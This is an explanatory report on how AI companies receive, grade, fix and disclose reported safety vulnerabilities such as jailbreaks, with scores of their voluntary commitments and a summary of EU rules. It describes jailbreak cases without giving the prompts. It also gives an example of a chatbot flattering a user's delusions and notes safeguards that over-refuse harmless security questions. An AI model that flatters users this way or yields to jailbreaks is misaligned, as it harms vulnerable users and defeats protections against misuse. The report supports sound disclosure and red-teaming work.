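# How AI companies are expected to handle reported safety vulnerabilities, and what they do

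## What a reported safety vulnerability is, and what counts as fixing it

A safety vulnerability is a reproducible weakness that lets an AI system, such as a chatbot or coding agent, cause or assist harm its developer says it should prevent. The harm might be helping someone write malicious software or urging a person in crisis to hurt themselves. Developers try to prevent such harm with safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they add protections around it such as classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Safeguards sometimes fail, and academics, hired testers, government institutes and ordinary users find the failures and report them to the company.

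Most of the vocabulary for handling reports of AI flaws comes from software, where companies have received such reports from outsiders for about thirty years, according to Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They also argue that software procedures fit AI models badly unless someone adapts them, and the word "fixed" is one example of the poor fit.

### Three kinds of finding

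Imagine a company that sells a chatbot, and three people who write to it in the same week.

In the first case, a customer opened her chat history and found another customer's conversations in it. This is an ordinary security flaw in the software around the model, not in the model itself. The software failed to check who was requesting the conversations. An engineer can find the faulty check, correct it and confirm that the leak has stopped.

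The second has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, and the chatbot now answers questions about cyberattacks that it should refuse. This is a safeguard weakness. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, even in unrelated domains, from narrow ones, which work for only one or a few. One universal jailbreak that circulated in ChatGPT's early days unlocked content on cyber offence and chemical and biological weapons, as well as prohibited sexual content.

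People can disagree sharply about which sort of vulnerability they are looking at. Within days of Anthropic's release of its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic described this as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" backed only by verbal evidence. The administration stressed that the report came from a credible partner. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then cut off public access entirely. The severity was still in dispute when CNAS wrote about the case later that month.

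The third letter comes from a man whose brother has spent weeks telling the chatbot that television presenters are sending him coded messages. The chatbot has agreed with him and praised his insight. This is a behavioural flaw. Nobody attacked the chatbot, and the person harmed is the user. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Shayne Longpre and Ruth Appel, researchers who want AI companies to open up to outside reports, mention bad mental-health advice among the harms that AI systems already cause.

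Existing definitions cover these letters unevenly. The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities limits the word to weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". That clearly includes the leaked chat history and excludes the flattered delusion, while the jailbreak falls somewhere in between. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Using this term requires somebody to write down the intent and scope first, and then settle arguments about them. A reporter can assemble damning examples from a system that works about as well as anyone could expect, and a company can dismiss a valid report by citing statistics that no outsider can verify to claim that the system is operating within its normal range.

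Not every bad answer deserves a report, either. Cattell and colleagues observe that users of a spam filter expect it to miss the odd message, so a complaint about one missed email gives the maker little to work with, whereas an easy recipe for getting any email past the filter is valuable. Similarly, a single odd chatbot transcript is an incident. It becomes a vulnerability when somebody can reproduce the behaviour or show that it happens often enough to matter, though for some behaviours a single occurrence is enough.

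### How software companies handle a report

The standard practice in software is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the company that makes the product (the "vendor") and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the people involved as repeatedly asking what they should do with what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. They can stop when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

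A vendor prepares for this by publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a weakness, which systems they may test and what the vendor will do with the report. The fullest recent advice on writing one is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote together with the National Security Agency and the Japanese, Dutch and British cybersecurity bodies. They recommend:

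- a reporting channel separate from customer support, where reports tend to get overlooked or leak out by accident;
- contact with the researcher within a set time, for example two to three business days;
- safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and within the rules;
- a chance for the researcher to check the fix;
- a search for other weaknesses of the same class, so that the vendor does more than close the one example it received;
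- no blanket secrecy agreements and no silent fixes, where a vendor repairs something without mentioning it.

The objection to silent fixes is that customers are far less likely to install an update when nobody has told them what it is for.

Some vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. CISA and its partners suggest that vendors consider offering one as an incentive, alongside public recognition.

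Once the vendor has confirmed a vulnerability, it can be assigned a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a catalogue number that shows people are discussing the same weakness. Authorised organisations, many of them vendors numbering flaws in their own products, issue these identifiers. The public record should also include a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which estimates how much technical damage the weakness could do and how likely it is to be exploited. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if a weakness affects many vendors, a coordinating body such as CERT/CC or CISA can pass the report on and arrange a common publication date.

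The embargo is the period before publication when the reporter keeps the vulnerability private, and its length is an old dispute in the field. Publishing early tells attackers about a weakness that users can't yet fix. Waiting leaves those users exposed to anyone who finds the same weakness independently. CISA and its partners caution that long embargoes don't necessarily reduce risk and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

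Two deadlines serve as reference points. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier if attackers are already using the weakness, or later if the repair requires a change to an industry standard. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If a fix reaches users in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people can install it. If not, the team publishes on day 90, or up to 14 days later if the vendor commits to releasing a fix in that extra time. The deadline is seven days for weaknesses that attackers are already using.

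Project Zero bases its defence of hard deadlines on experience. Its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors set the timetable, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. By July 2025, with deadlines in force, the team counted 95.5% of 2,131 vulnerabilities as fixed in time, including those fixed during a grace period. Among the 1,927 cases since the team introduced grace extensions, vendors fixed 1,629, or about 85%, within 90 days. A lone researcher shouldn't expect the same results, because these vendors were dealing with Google, and Project Zero acknowledges that some put its reports ahead of reports that carry no deadline.

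When a vendor declines to fix a bug, Project Zero publishes the technical details under the label "WontFix", reasoning that a bug the vendor doesn't consider a security problem needs no secrecy. AI companies' bug bounties often cover security flaws but exclude jailbreaks. By Project Zero's reasoning, someone whose jailbreak report was rejected would be free to publish it.

Publishing unfixed AI vulnerabilities would be riskier than publishing unfixed software bugs. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed bugs barely helps attackers, because they usually have to combine each bug with others and do a lot more work to build a working attack. A jailbreak that works by pasting text into a chat window takes almost no further effort to use.

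### What the ISO standards ask, and three meanings of "fixed"

Two international standards from ISO and IEC set out how vendors should handle reported vulnerabilities. They are meant to be used together.

ISO/IEC 29147, which Europe adopted as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), covers how vendors that choose to practise disclosure deal with outside parties. This includes receiving, tracking and acknowledging reports, publishing advisories (notices to users about a weakness and what to do about it), and maintaining a public disclosure policy. The policy must include a preferred means of contact. Stating the policy's scope is recommended, and a disclosure timeline is optional, so a vendor can follow the standard without committing to one.

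ISO/IEC 30111 (*Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes*, 2019) covers how a vendor handles vulnerabilities internally. It requires the vendor to keep an internal policy on how it investigates and remedies them. It recommends that this policy list the departments responsible, guard against premature leaks and include a target schedule for developing fixes. It also recommends a documented procedure for tracking every report and a single entry point for reports, typically an email address or a web form.

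The definition of "remediation" in ISO/IEC 29147 matters more for AI than any of these duties. The standard defines it as a change made "to remove or mitigate a vulnerability", so making a weakness harder to exploit counts even if the weakness remains. Project Zero is stricter about delivery, since a fix meets its deadline only if it is available to users. Willis (2025) announces a trial in which Project Zero makes public within about a week that it has filed a report, and is stricter still in holding that nothing is fixed for end users until they have downloaded and installed the update. These three meanings usually converge after a few weeks in ordinary software, but they may never do so for an AI model, because removing the vulnerability may not be possible.

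### Why a model cannot simply be patched

A conventional bug can be fixed by rewriting the faulty code, such as a line that fails to check a password. A model's tendency to refuse or comply comes from training, so there is no such line to rewrite. Cattell and colleagues list the alternatives as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for, all of which take much more work than a patch. Companies can add or adjust safeguards around the model more quickly, but the underlying weakness may remain. CNAS explains that a model learns the boundary between what to answer and what to refuse from examples and never generalises perfectly from them, so some part of the boundary stays exploitable.

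How much this matters in practice is less settled than the theory. CNAS reports that by January 2026 an Anthropic defence had withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks by testers without a universal jailbreak, though the testers still found narrow ones. In April the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also took hours to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 in single exchanges, and days to extend the attack to longer tasks. These results suggest that withstanding past attacks is weak evidence that a defence will withstand new ones, but they involve different systems and different attacks, so they don't show that any one defence weakened over time.

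Chance also makes a fix harder to judge. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, and Cattell and colleagues note that models lack the distinct "exploited" and "not exploited" states that make a software bug easy to confirm. A change that cuts an attack's success rate from 70% to 5% is an improvement, but it may not count as a fix, because a patient attacker can just try again. A few tests can also miss the remaining risk. If each try is independent, an attack that still succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and a tester would need 59 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears. That rate is even harder to measure for the flattered delusion, since two careful readers may not agree on which answers are flattery.

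The same weakness also often exists in several companies' models at once. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable, and they complain that researchers who find one often tell only one developer. When software products share a flawed component, its maker can write one patch for all of them. AI companies each have to work out their own mitigation, and anything one company publishes before the others have finished may help attackers. Companies also build models into products without saying so, which makes it hard to know who should be told about a flaw. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send reports to everyone affected and set the embargo.

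A classifier that blocks questions about cyberattacks will also block some from people who defend networks, whereas a corrected permission check locks out only people who shouldn't have had access. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious, knowing they would sometimes stop harmless requests. A company can nearly always make a particular jailbreak fail by refusing more, so a report that an attack no longer works is incomplete without some idea of which harmless requests are now refused too.

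Models are easier to fix in one respect, because most consumer models run on the company's own servers and a change can reach every user without anyone installing anything. But users can't see which version they are talking to, and after a change outsiders can't reproduce the old behaviour to prove it existed. Anyone filing a report should therefore keep the exact transcripts and timestamps and include them in the report.

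### Six stages, and one invented report

CERT/CC, adapting ISO/IEC 30111, divides the life of a software vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Deployment mostly disappears for a model on the company's own servers. CERT/CC treats checking the fix as the reporter's part in remediation, but here it needs its own stage because of the chance and variation described above. That gives six stages on the company's side.

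| Stage | What has happened | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The report has arrived in a channel the company monitors | Nobody has read it |
| Acknowledged | A person at the company has told the reporter that they have it | Nobody has tried to reproduce it |
| Graded | Staff have examined the claim and decided how serious it is | The grade is "not a problem", and nothing will change |
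| Mitigated | The company has changed something to make the weakness harder to exploit | Variants of the attack still work |
| Retested | Someone has repeated the attack and its variants on the changed system | The mitigation failed the test |
| Disclosed | The company or the reporter has told the public or other affected companies | The weakness is still open |

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes a chatbot give prohibited help with cyberattacks in 14 of 20 attempts. She reports it through the company's web form and gets an automatic message with a ticket number. At that point the company has received the report, and its press office could tell a journalist that the company has responded.

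On Wednesday an employee acknowledges the report and thanks her by name. A week later the safety team has reproduced the attack in 11 of 20 attempts, found that it works for most cyber requests but for nothing else, and graded it as serious. The team could instead have graded it as minor and closed the ticket, and the company would still have responded, arguably quite promptly, to her report.

On day 20 the company updates a classifier, and the researcher's original prompt now fails every time. The weakness is mitigated, and the company may call it remediated in the sense of ISO/IEC 29147. It will probably email her that the issue is fixed. When she retests on day 24, the original fails in all 20 attempts, but a reworded variant succeeds in 6 of 20. The company changes the classifier again on day 52, after which neither the original nor any of her variants succeeds in 60 attempts each. It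 also checks a sample of ordinary security questions, finds that the system now refuses a few more of them than before, and decides to accept this. On day 80 it publishes a short account with her name on it and sends the details to two competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

A working mitigation isn't guaranteed to come before disclosure. If she had taken the report to CERT/CC, and CERT/CC had accepted the case and kept to its usual 45 days, disclosure would have come a week before the mitigation that worked.

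## What companies have promised, and how the promises score

Almost nothing required the company in that invented case to handle the report as it did. In 2023 and 2024, AI companies gave governments voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no penalty if broken. Under these commitments, an outsider can expect somewhere to send a finding, or a chance of payment for it. The shared wording on outside reports doesn't require companies to fix the weakness, and it sets no deadline.

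### The wording on outside reports

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments on AI safety to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The fourth commitment covers flaws that outsiders find. In it, the companies acknowledged that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They promised either to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses", such as unsafe behaviour, or "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs".

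The companies promised to reward people who report vulnerabilities. This requires some way to submit reports, but the companies did not commit to replying to them or fixing the vulnerabilities.

The July version of the promise also covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. Under a strict reading, no company had promised a bounty for flaws in GPT-4 itself. The September version changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

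The same year, the British government published a paper on safety processes for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It called instead for "clear, user-friendly, and publicly described processes for receiving model vulnerability reports" and considered it crucial that these "function effectively". Adam Jones, who tested the companies' compliance a few months later, quotes the passage in *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?* (2024). His definition of a model vulnerability, based on the government's paper, explicitly includes jailbreaks, along with bias, potential for misuse and even general performance problems. The government also wanted legal safe harbour for researchers working on ordinary cybersecurity flaws.

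A researcher with a jailbreak does better under the British wording, which requires a public, working reporting channel, although it gives her no reward. But the government wrote that list and each company replied in its own words, so anyone who wants to hold a company to a British promise has to check that company's reply. Jones counts seven companies that made British commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

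In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Seven of them had not signed the American text, including xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. The signatories promised to give third parties an incentive to find and report problems, but they promised nothing more about outside reports. Their main promise was to each publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what level it considers too dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches that level.

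These frameworks mostly cover the company's own measurements. An outside report can still bear on them, for example when a jailbreak defeats a safeguard that the company relies on to keep a dangerous capability out of reach. It is unclear what the reporter can expect in that case. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave write that companies listen but dispute the severity, decide alone when to update safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act on a particular finding. Both want the system reformed, and their account comes from their own experience reporting jailbreaks to developers, not from a sample of cases.

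The newest American texts add little for outsiders who report vulnerabilities. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. In a coalition letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still urging the White House to publish the framework, so nobody outside the process could then check whether it covered outside reports. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could examine how a company handles reports, but those terms don't require it.

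The table compares the wording on outside reports only.

| Text | Channel | Reward | Reply | Fix | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Implied by the bounty | Yes, but the company can choose for what | No | No | No |
| UK government paper, 2023 | Yes, public and easy to use | No | Only in that the process must "function effectively" | No | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Implied | An unspecified incentive | No | No | No |
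| Companies' own frameworks and programmes, 2026 | Differs by company | At some companies, for some subjects | No common promise | No guarantee | The company sets its own |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### How a bounty can exclude jailbreaks and still comply

Suppose a company has run a bug bounty for its website since 2018 and signed the White House commitments in 2023. It adds its chatbot to the bounty. It pays for ways to read other customers' conversations or take over their accounts, but does not accept jailbreaks. When the researcher from the invented case submits the jailbreak that worked in 14 of 20 attempts, the company closes her report as out of scope.

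The company has kept its promise, though she might reasonably think otherwise. The commitment lets a company either set up a reward for weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors" or include AI systems in a bounty it already runs. Only the first option mentions unsafe behaviour. The second doesn't specify which flaws in an AI system the company has to pay for, so adding the chatbot to the existing programme was enough to comply.

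The wording that the companies signed doesn't require a bounty to cover jailbreaks. The best argument against this reading is that the drafters probably wanted such coverage. In the commitment's opening, the companies accept that weaknesses can survive red-teaming. Elsewhere they agree to red-team for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, so the surviving weaknesses presumably include the kind that a jailbreak exposes, and a bounty that excludes them wouldn't serve the commitment's purpose.

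In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's bounties technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked companies' safety efforts, told the publication that even a bounty excluding many model issues "arguably complies". Yet Transformer counted OpenAI's exclusion of model issues as a failure to keep the commitment. The two judgements are hard to reconcile, and the commitment's wording is loose enough to support either.

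Under the British government's wording, however, a model vulnerability includes a jailbreak. A company that had adopted that wording would need to give the researcher somewhere to report hers and make sure the process worked, though it could still decline to pay her.

### What the checks found

In February 2024, Jones checked whether the 15 companies that had by then signed the American commitments had working channels for reporting cybersecurity flaws and model vulnerabilities. He looked up how each company received these reports, sent in test reports and gave each company a mark out of 20. He also included a separate entry for Google DeepMind on the British side.

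The median score was 12, and seven of the 16 entries scored below 10. A company that only listed a contact email and answered its messages would have scored 17, and only four entries scored higher. Companies handled cybersecurity reports much better than reports about models, and those that used one process for both scored higher. Jones suggests that the security processes have been tested more, or that companies take them more seriously. He also found a plain email address for every company's press contact within minutes, and concluded that companies can make a contact easy to find when they have a commercial reason to.

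His scores cover only the first steps in handling a report. Of the 20 points, 17 were for having an address for reports and replying to them, so a company could score well without grading or fixing anything. He also tested at only one point in time, and a company might treat a real, alarming report better or worse than a test message.

Wang and colleagues instead scored 16 companies on their documents. They divided the eight American commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which made 480 judgements in total. Two team members made each judgement independently. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. A company earned a point only if its own public documents contained enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

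The average company scored 53.3% across all 30 indicators. (The abstract of the published version gives 54%, and other editions give 52%.) Two indicators concern outside reports: whether the company set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether it included AI systems in an existing bug bounty. Companies averaged 34.4% on these two, and eight scored zero.

The table shows the results of both checks. The yes-or-no answers come from Wang and colleagues' longer edition, which lists them by company.

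| Company | Test reports, February 2024 (out of 20) | Set up a bounty, contest or prize (end of 2024) | Included AI in an existing bounty (end of 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 20 (Google DeepMind: 18) | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | 20 | No | No |
| Microsoft | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Inflection | 16 | Yes | No |
| Meta | 14 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | 12 | No | No |
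| Salesforce | 9 | No | No |
| Adobe | 6 | No | Yes |
| Amazon | 6 | No | Yes |
| IBM | 5 | No | No |
| Palantir | 5 | No | No |
| Scale AI | 4 | No | No |
| Stability AI | 1 | No | No |
| Apple | Had not yet signed | No | No |

The 34.4% score understates compliance because the companies promised to do one of two things, and Wang and colleagues awarded a point for each. A company that did exactly what it had promised could score 50%. Google and Adobe each lost a point because they had extended an existing bounty instead of founding a new one, while Anthropic received both points for a single announcement. If either option is enough, as the "or" in the commitment implies, eight of the 16 companies complied. That is still a poor result, because a company that already had a bounty could keep the promise by adding a product to its list.

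Companies' size and early involvement seem to affect their scores. Six of the signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 75% on the two reporting indicators, against 10% for the other ten. But all six had either signed in the first round or already run large security programmes for years, and most had done both, so the scores can't show that membership made the difference.

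The two checks scored Nvidia very differently. Jones gave it full marks and praised its contact point for model vulnerabilities as exceptionally clear. Wang and colleagues gave it zero for outside reports because they found no bounty that covered its AI systems. OpenAI scored much higher with Wang and colleagues than with Jones. The ten months between the checks may explain part of these differences, but the checks also measured different things. The test reports matter more to a researcher who mainly wants an answer, and the bounties to one who wants payment.

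### Whether the scores measure publicity or conduct

A company may keep a promise without publishing evidence that it did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. If their scores mainly reflect how much each company writes about itself, a low score is weak evidence that the company broke a promise.

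Cohere's zero supports this objection. The company's disclosure policy described an invitation-only bounty, but the scorers gave it no point because they found too little information to judge what the programme did. Anthropic's bounty was also invitation-only, but it earned the point because Anthropic had described it in more detail. The difference in scores may reflect a worse programme at Cohere or only a shorter description.

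Still, the objection is weaker for reporting channels than for most other promises, because publicising a channel is a large part of making it usable by outsiders. A company can guard its model files well without telling anyone how, and secrecy may even help, but outsiders can't send reports through a channel they can't find. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that companies have good reason to advertise bounties if they want submissions. An unadvertised programme can serve invited testers, but not a customer who finds a flaw by accident.

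Asking companies directly didn't produce better results either. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* put questions to the first seven signatories, giving them a chance to mention work they hadn't publicised, and six answered. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as showing evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on outside reporting.

Documents are more misleading in the other direction, when a company has published a reporting channel but nobody seems to answer it. The bounty page of xAI, now SpaceXAI, directs people with model issues to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he received only an automated response. A scorer working from documents would have found a dedicated address for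 safety reports and might well have awarded a point. One unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats reports in general, but a scorer couldn't discover this kind of failure by reading policy pages.

Adobe and Amazon may be milder examples. Both included AI systems in their bounties, and each scored 6 out of 20 when Jones tested them. They could have improved in the ten months between the two checks.

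Figures on what happened to the reports would be better evidence. Google released some in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, covering the first year after it began offering rewards for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. It received over 140 reports, and about one in six (roughly 23) led a product team to make a mitigation. The rate may be low because bounty programmes commonly receive many invalid or duplicate reports. Google found a similar rate across its wider programme, so there is no sign here that it neglected AI reports compared with others. The company chose what to publish, and the figures don't cover how long the changes took or whether they kept working. They are also little help on jailbreaks, which the bounty excluded.

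A zero from Wang and colleagues is therefore fairly good evidence that an ordinary outsider would have struggled to find a bounty for that company's AI systems at the end of 2024, but a full score is weak evidence that the company would have handled that person's report properly. To address this, the team recommends that companies publish what they did about each part of a commitment, for instance six months after making it. They praise a page where Anthropic lists its commitments next to the actions it has taken, but point out that such a list doesn't show that the actions were sufficient.

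### What has changed since 2024

The February 2024 marks and December 2024 scores are too old to show what these companies do today. Inflection's good results and OpenAI's middling test mark both predate most of the current programmes.

For its July 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compiled a sheet covering seven companies. Only Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks. Google accepted several kinds of attack on its models but not jailbreaks, and Meta restricted its bounty to privacy and security. OpenAI had offered safety researchers early access but had not announced any payment. The sheet lists no programme for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu.

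Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both running bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic had also opened an unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use without signing such an agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Two companies thus keep the 2023 promise to reward reports of unsafe behaviour, but only for a few of the gravest subjects. Others still have the loophole shown in the worked example, including less famous companies. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (2026), a study of 264 AI vendors, distinguishes policies that welcome reports of AI vulnerabilities from those that exclude them or never mention them.

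The latest broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. Staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public material and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators as a guide. Two indicators are directly relevant here: "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities", under risk assessment, and "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications", under information sharing.

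| Company | Risk assessment, including bounties | Information sharing, including incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

The experts graded whole areas and chose their own weights, so there is no separate grade for bounties. Risk assessment has five other indicators, most of them about the tests that a company runs or commissions before release. OpenAI leads the area because of its broad evaluations and its work with external testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the risk assessment grades in their case against current disclosure practice, but a company could get a C+ there with a good bounty and weak testing, or with a weak bounty and good testing.

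In its index, the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", which would be a clear change from the privacy and security bounty of a year earlier. But a month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave listed Meta among the companies whose disclosure programmes exclude jailbreaks. Both can be true if Meta pays for reports of some catastrophic risks but not for ways to get past a model's refusals, or if they looked at different programmes. Anyone with a jailbreak of a Meta model should check the current scope before relying on either description.

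Evidence on how companies handle incidents, where something has already gone wrong, comes largely from what the companies write about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of formal response plans, with thresholds for escalating a problem and staff on call. It found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. An internal plan like OpenAI's may well help a company react quickly to a jailbreak, but it gives the person who reported the jailbreak no basis for demanding faster action if the company is slow.

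Companies can also take back voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development of new models if their models approached limits the companies had set, in some cases because competitors might not pause. Those pledges didn't concern outside reports, but they were among the most concrete commitments in the safety frameworks, and the companies needed no one's consent to revise them. A reporter relying on a company's policy should save a dated copy of it with the transcripts.

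President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments companies had made alongside it in 2023. The signatories intended to keep to those commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. How much of the bounty promise still applies therefore depends partly on what binding rules now require when an outsider reports a flaw.

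## What European Union law requires after a report

European Union law binds a company that receives a report, but mainly in its dealings with public authorities. Three laws are relevant: the AI Act, which regulates the most capable models; the Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of software and devices; and the revised Product Liability Directive, which determines who pays when a product injures someone. The fixed deadlines in the first two are for reports to authorities, and they start only once somebody has exploited the flaw or come to harm. If a researcher reports a jailbreak that nobody has misused, none of the three laws sets a deadline for the company to answer her or fix it.

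### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could do widespread damage to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a law firm's copy of the provision, lists three further duties:

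- to assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

Article 55 doesn't mention reports from outsiders. Those details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Its Safety and Security chapter is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but following it isn't conclusive proof. According to *Article 55*, an online guide to the provision, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

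The European Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories on the Commission's list. In mid-2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Unless Meta has signed since, someone reporting a flaw in a Meta model could therefore appeal to Article 55 but not to the Code's more specific promises below.

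### What the Code offers outside researchers

Signatories to the Code must give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable released model. Evaluators must also get access to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, if any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. That version shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, and so how much a jailbreak would matter. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission. None of this applies to a model that is no riskier than one the company has already established as safe.

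The Code also contains a safe harbour, under which a signatory may not take legal or technical action against evaluators, such as closing their accounts, because of their tests or publications. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's public disclosure procedure, which must state that the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings.

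The limit allows a longer delay when it is "exceptionally necessary", such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A company could argue this about almost any universal jailbreak that still works, so the limit is weakest for the most serious findings.

The Code does not make clear whether its safe harbour protects a researcher who never applied for access. It defines "independent external" by independence from the company, which would include such a researcher. But the safe harbour directly follows the rules on selecting evaluators and refers back to them, so it more plausibly protects only people the company has accepted. Anyone else would be safer checking the company's own safe harbour before testing.

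The Code also gives companies discretion over how ordinary outsiders can report flaws. It lists anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties as example methods for monitoring a model after release. A signatory must consider these but may choose other methods. Signatories must also have secure channels for reporting security issues and, where appropriate, bug bounties for testing their public-facing systems, or adopt equivalent measures. These security measures are meant to protect the model from theft and unauthorised access, and may not cover jailbreaks. For serious incidents, the company must tell users and other third parties about direct reporting channels "if available". The company doesn't have to acknowledge a report, explain how it graded the report or let the reporter retest the fix.

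### When a signatory has to fix something

The duty to fix vulnerabilities comes from the rules on acceptable risk. The Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example. Each signatory also defines how much of each systemic risk it will accept, with a safety margin for safeguards that people might circumvent. If a risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, as necessary, and assess the risk again.

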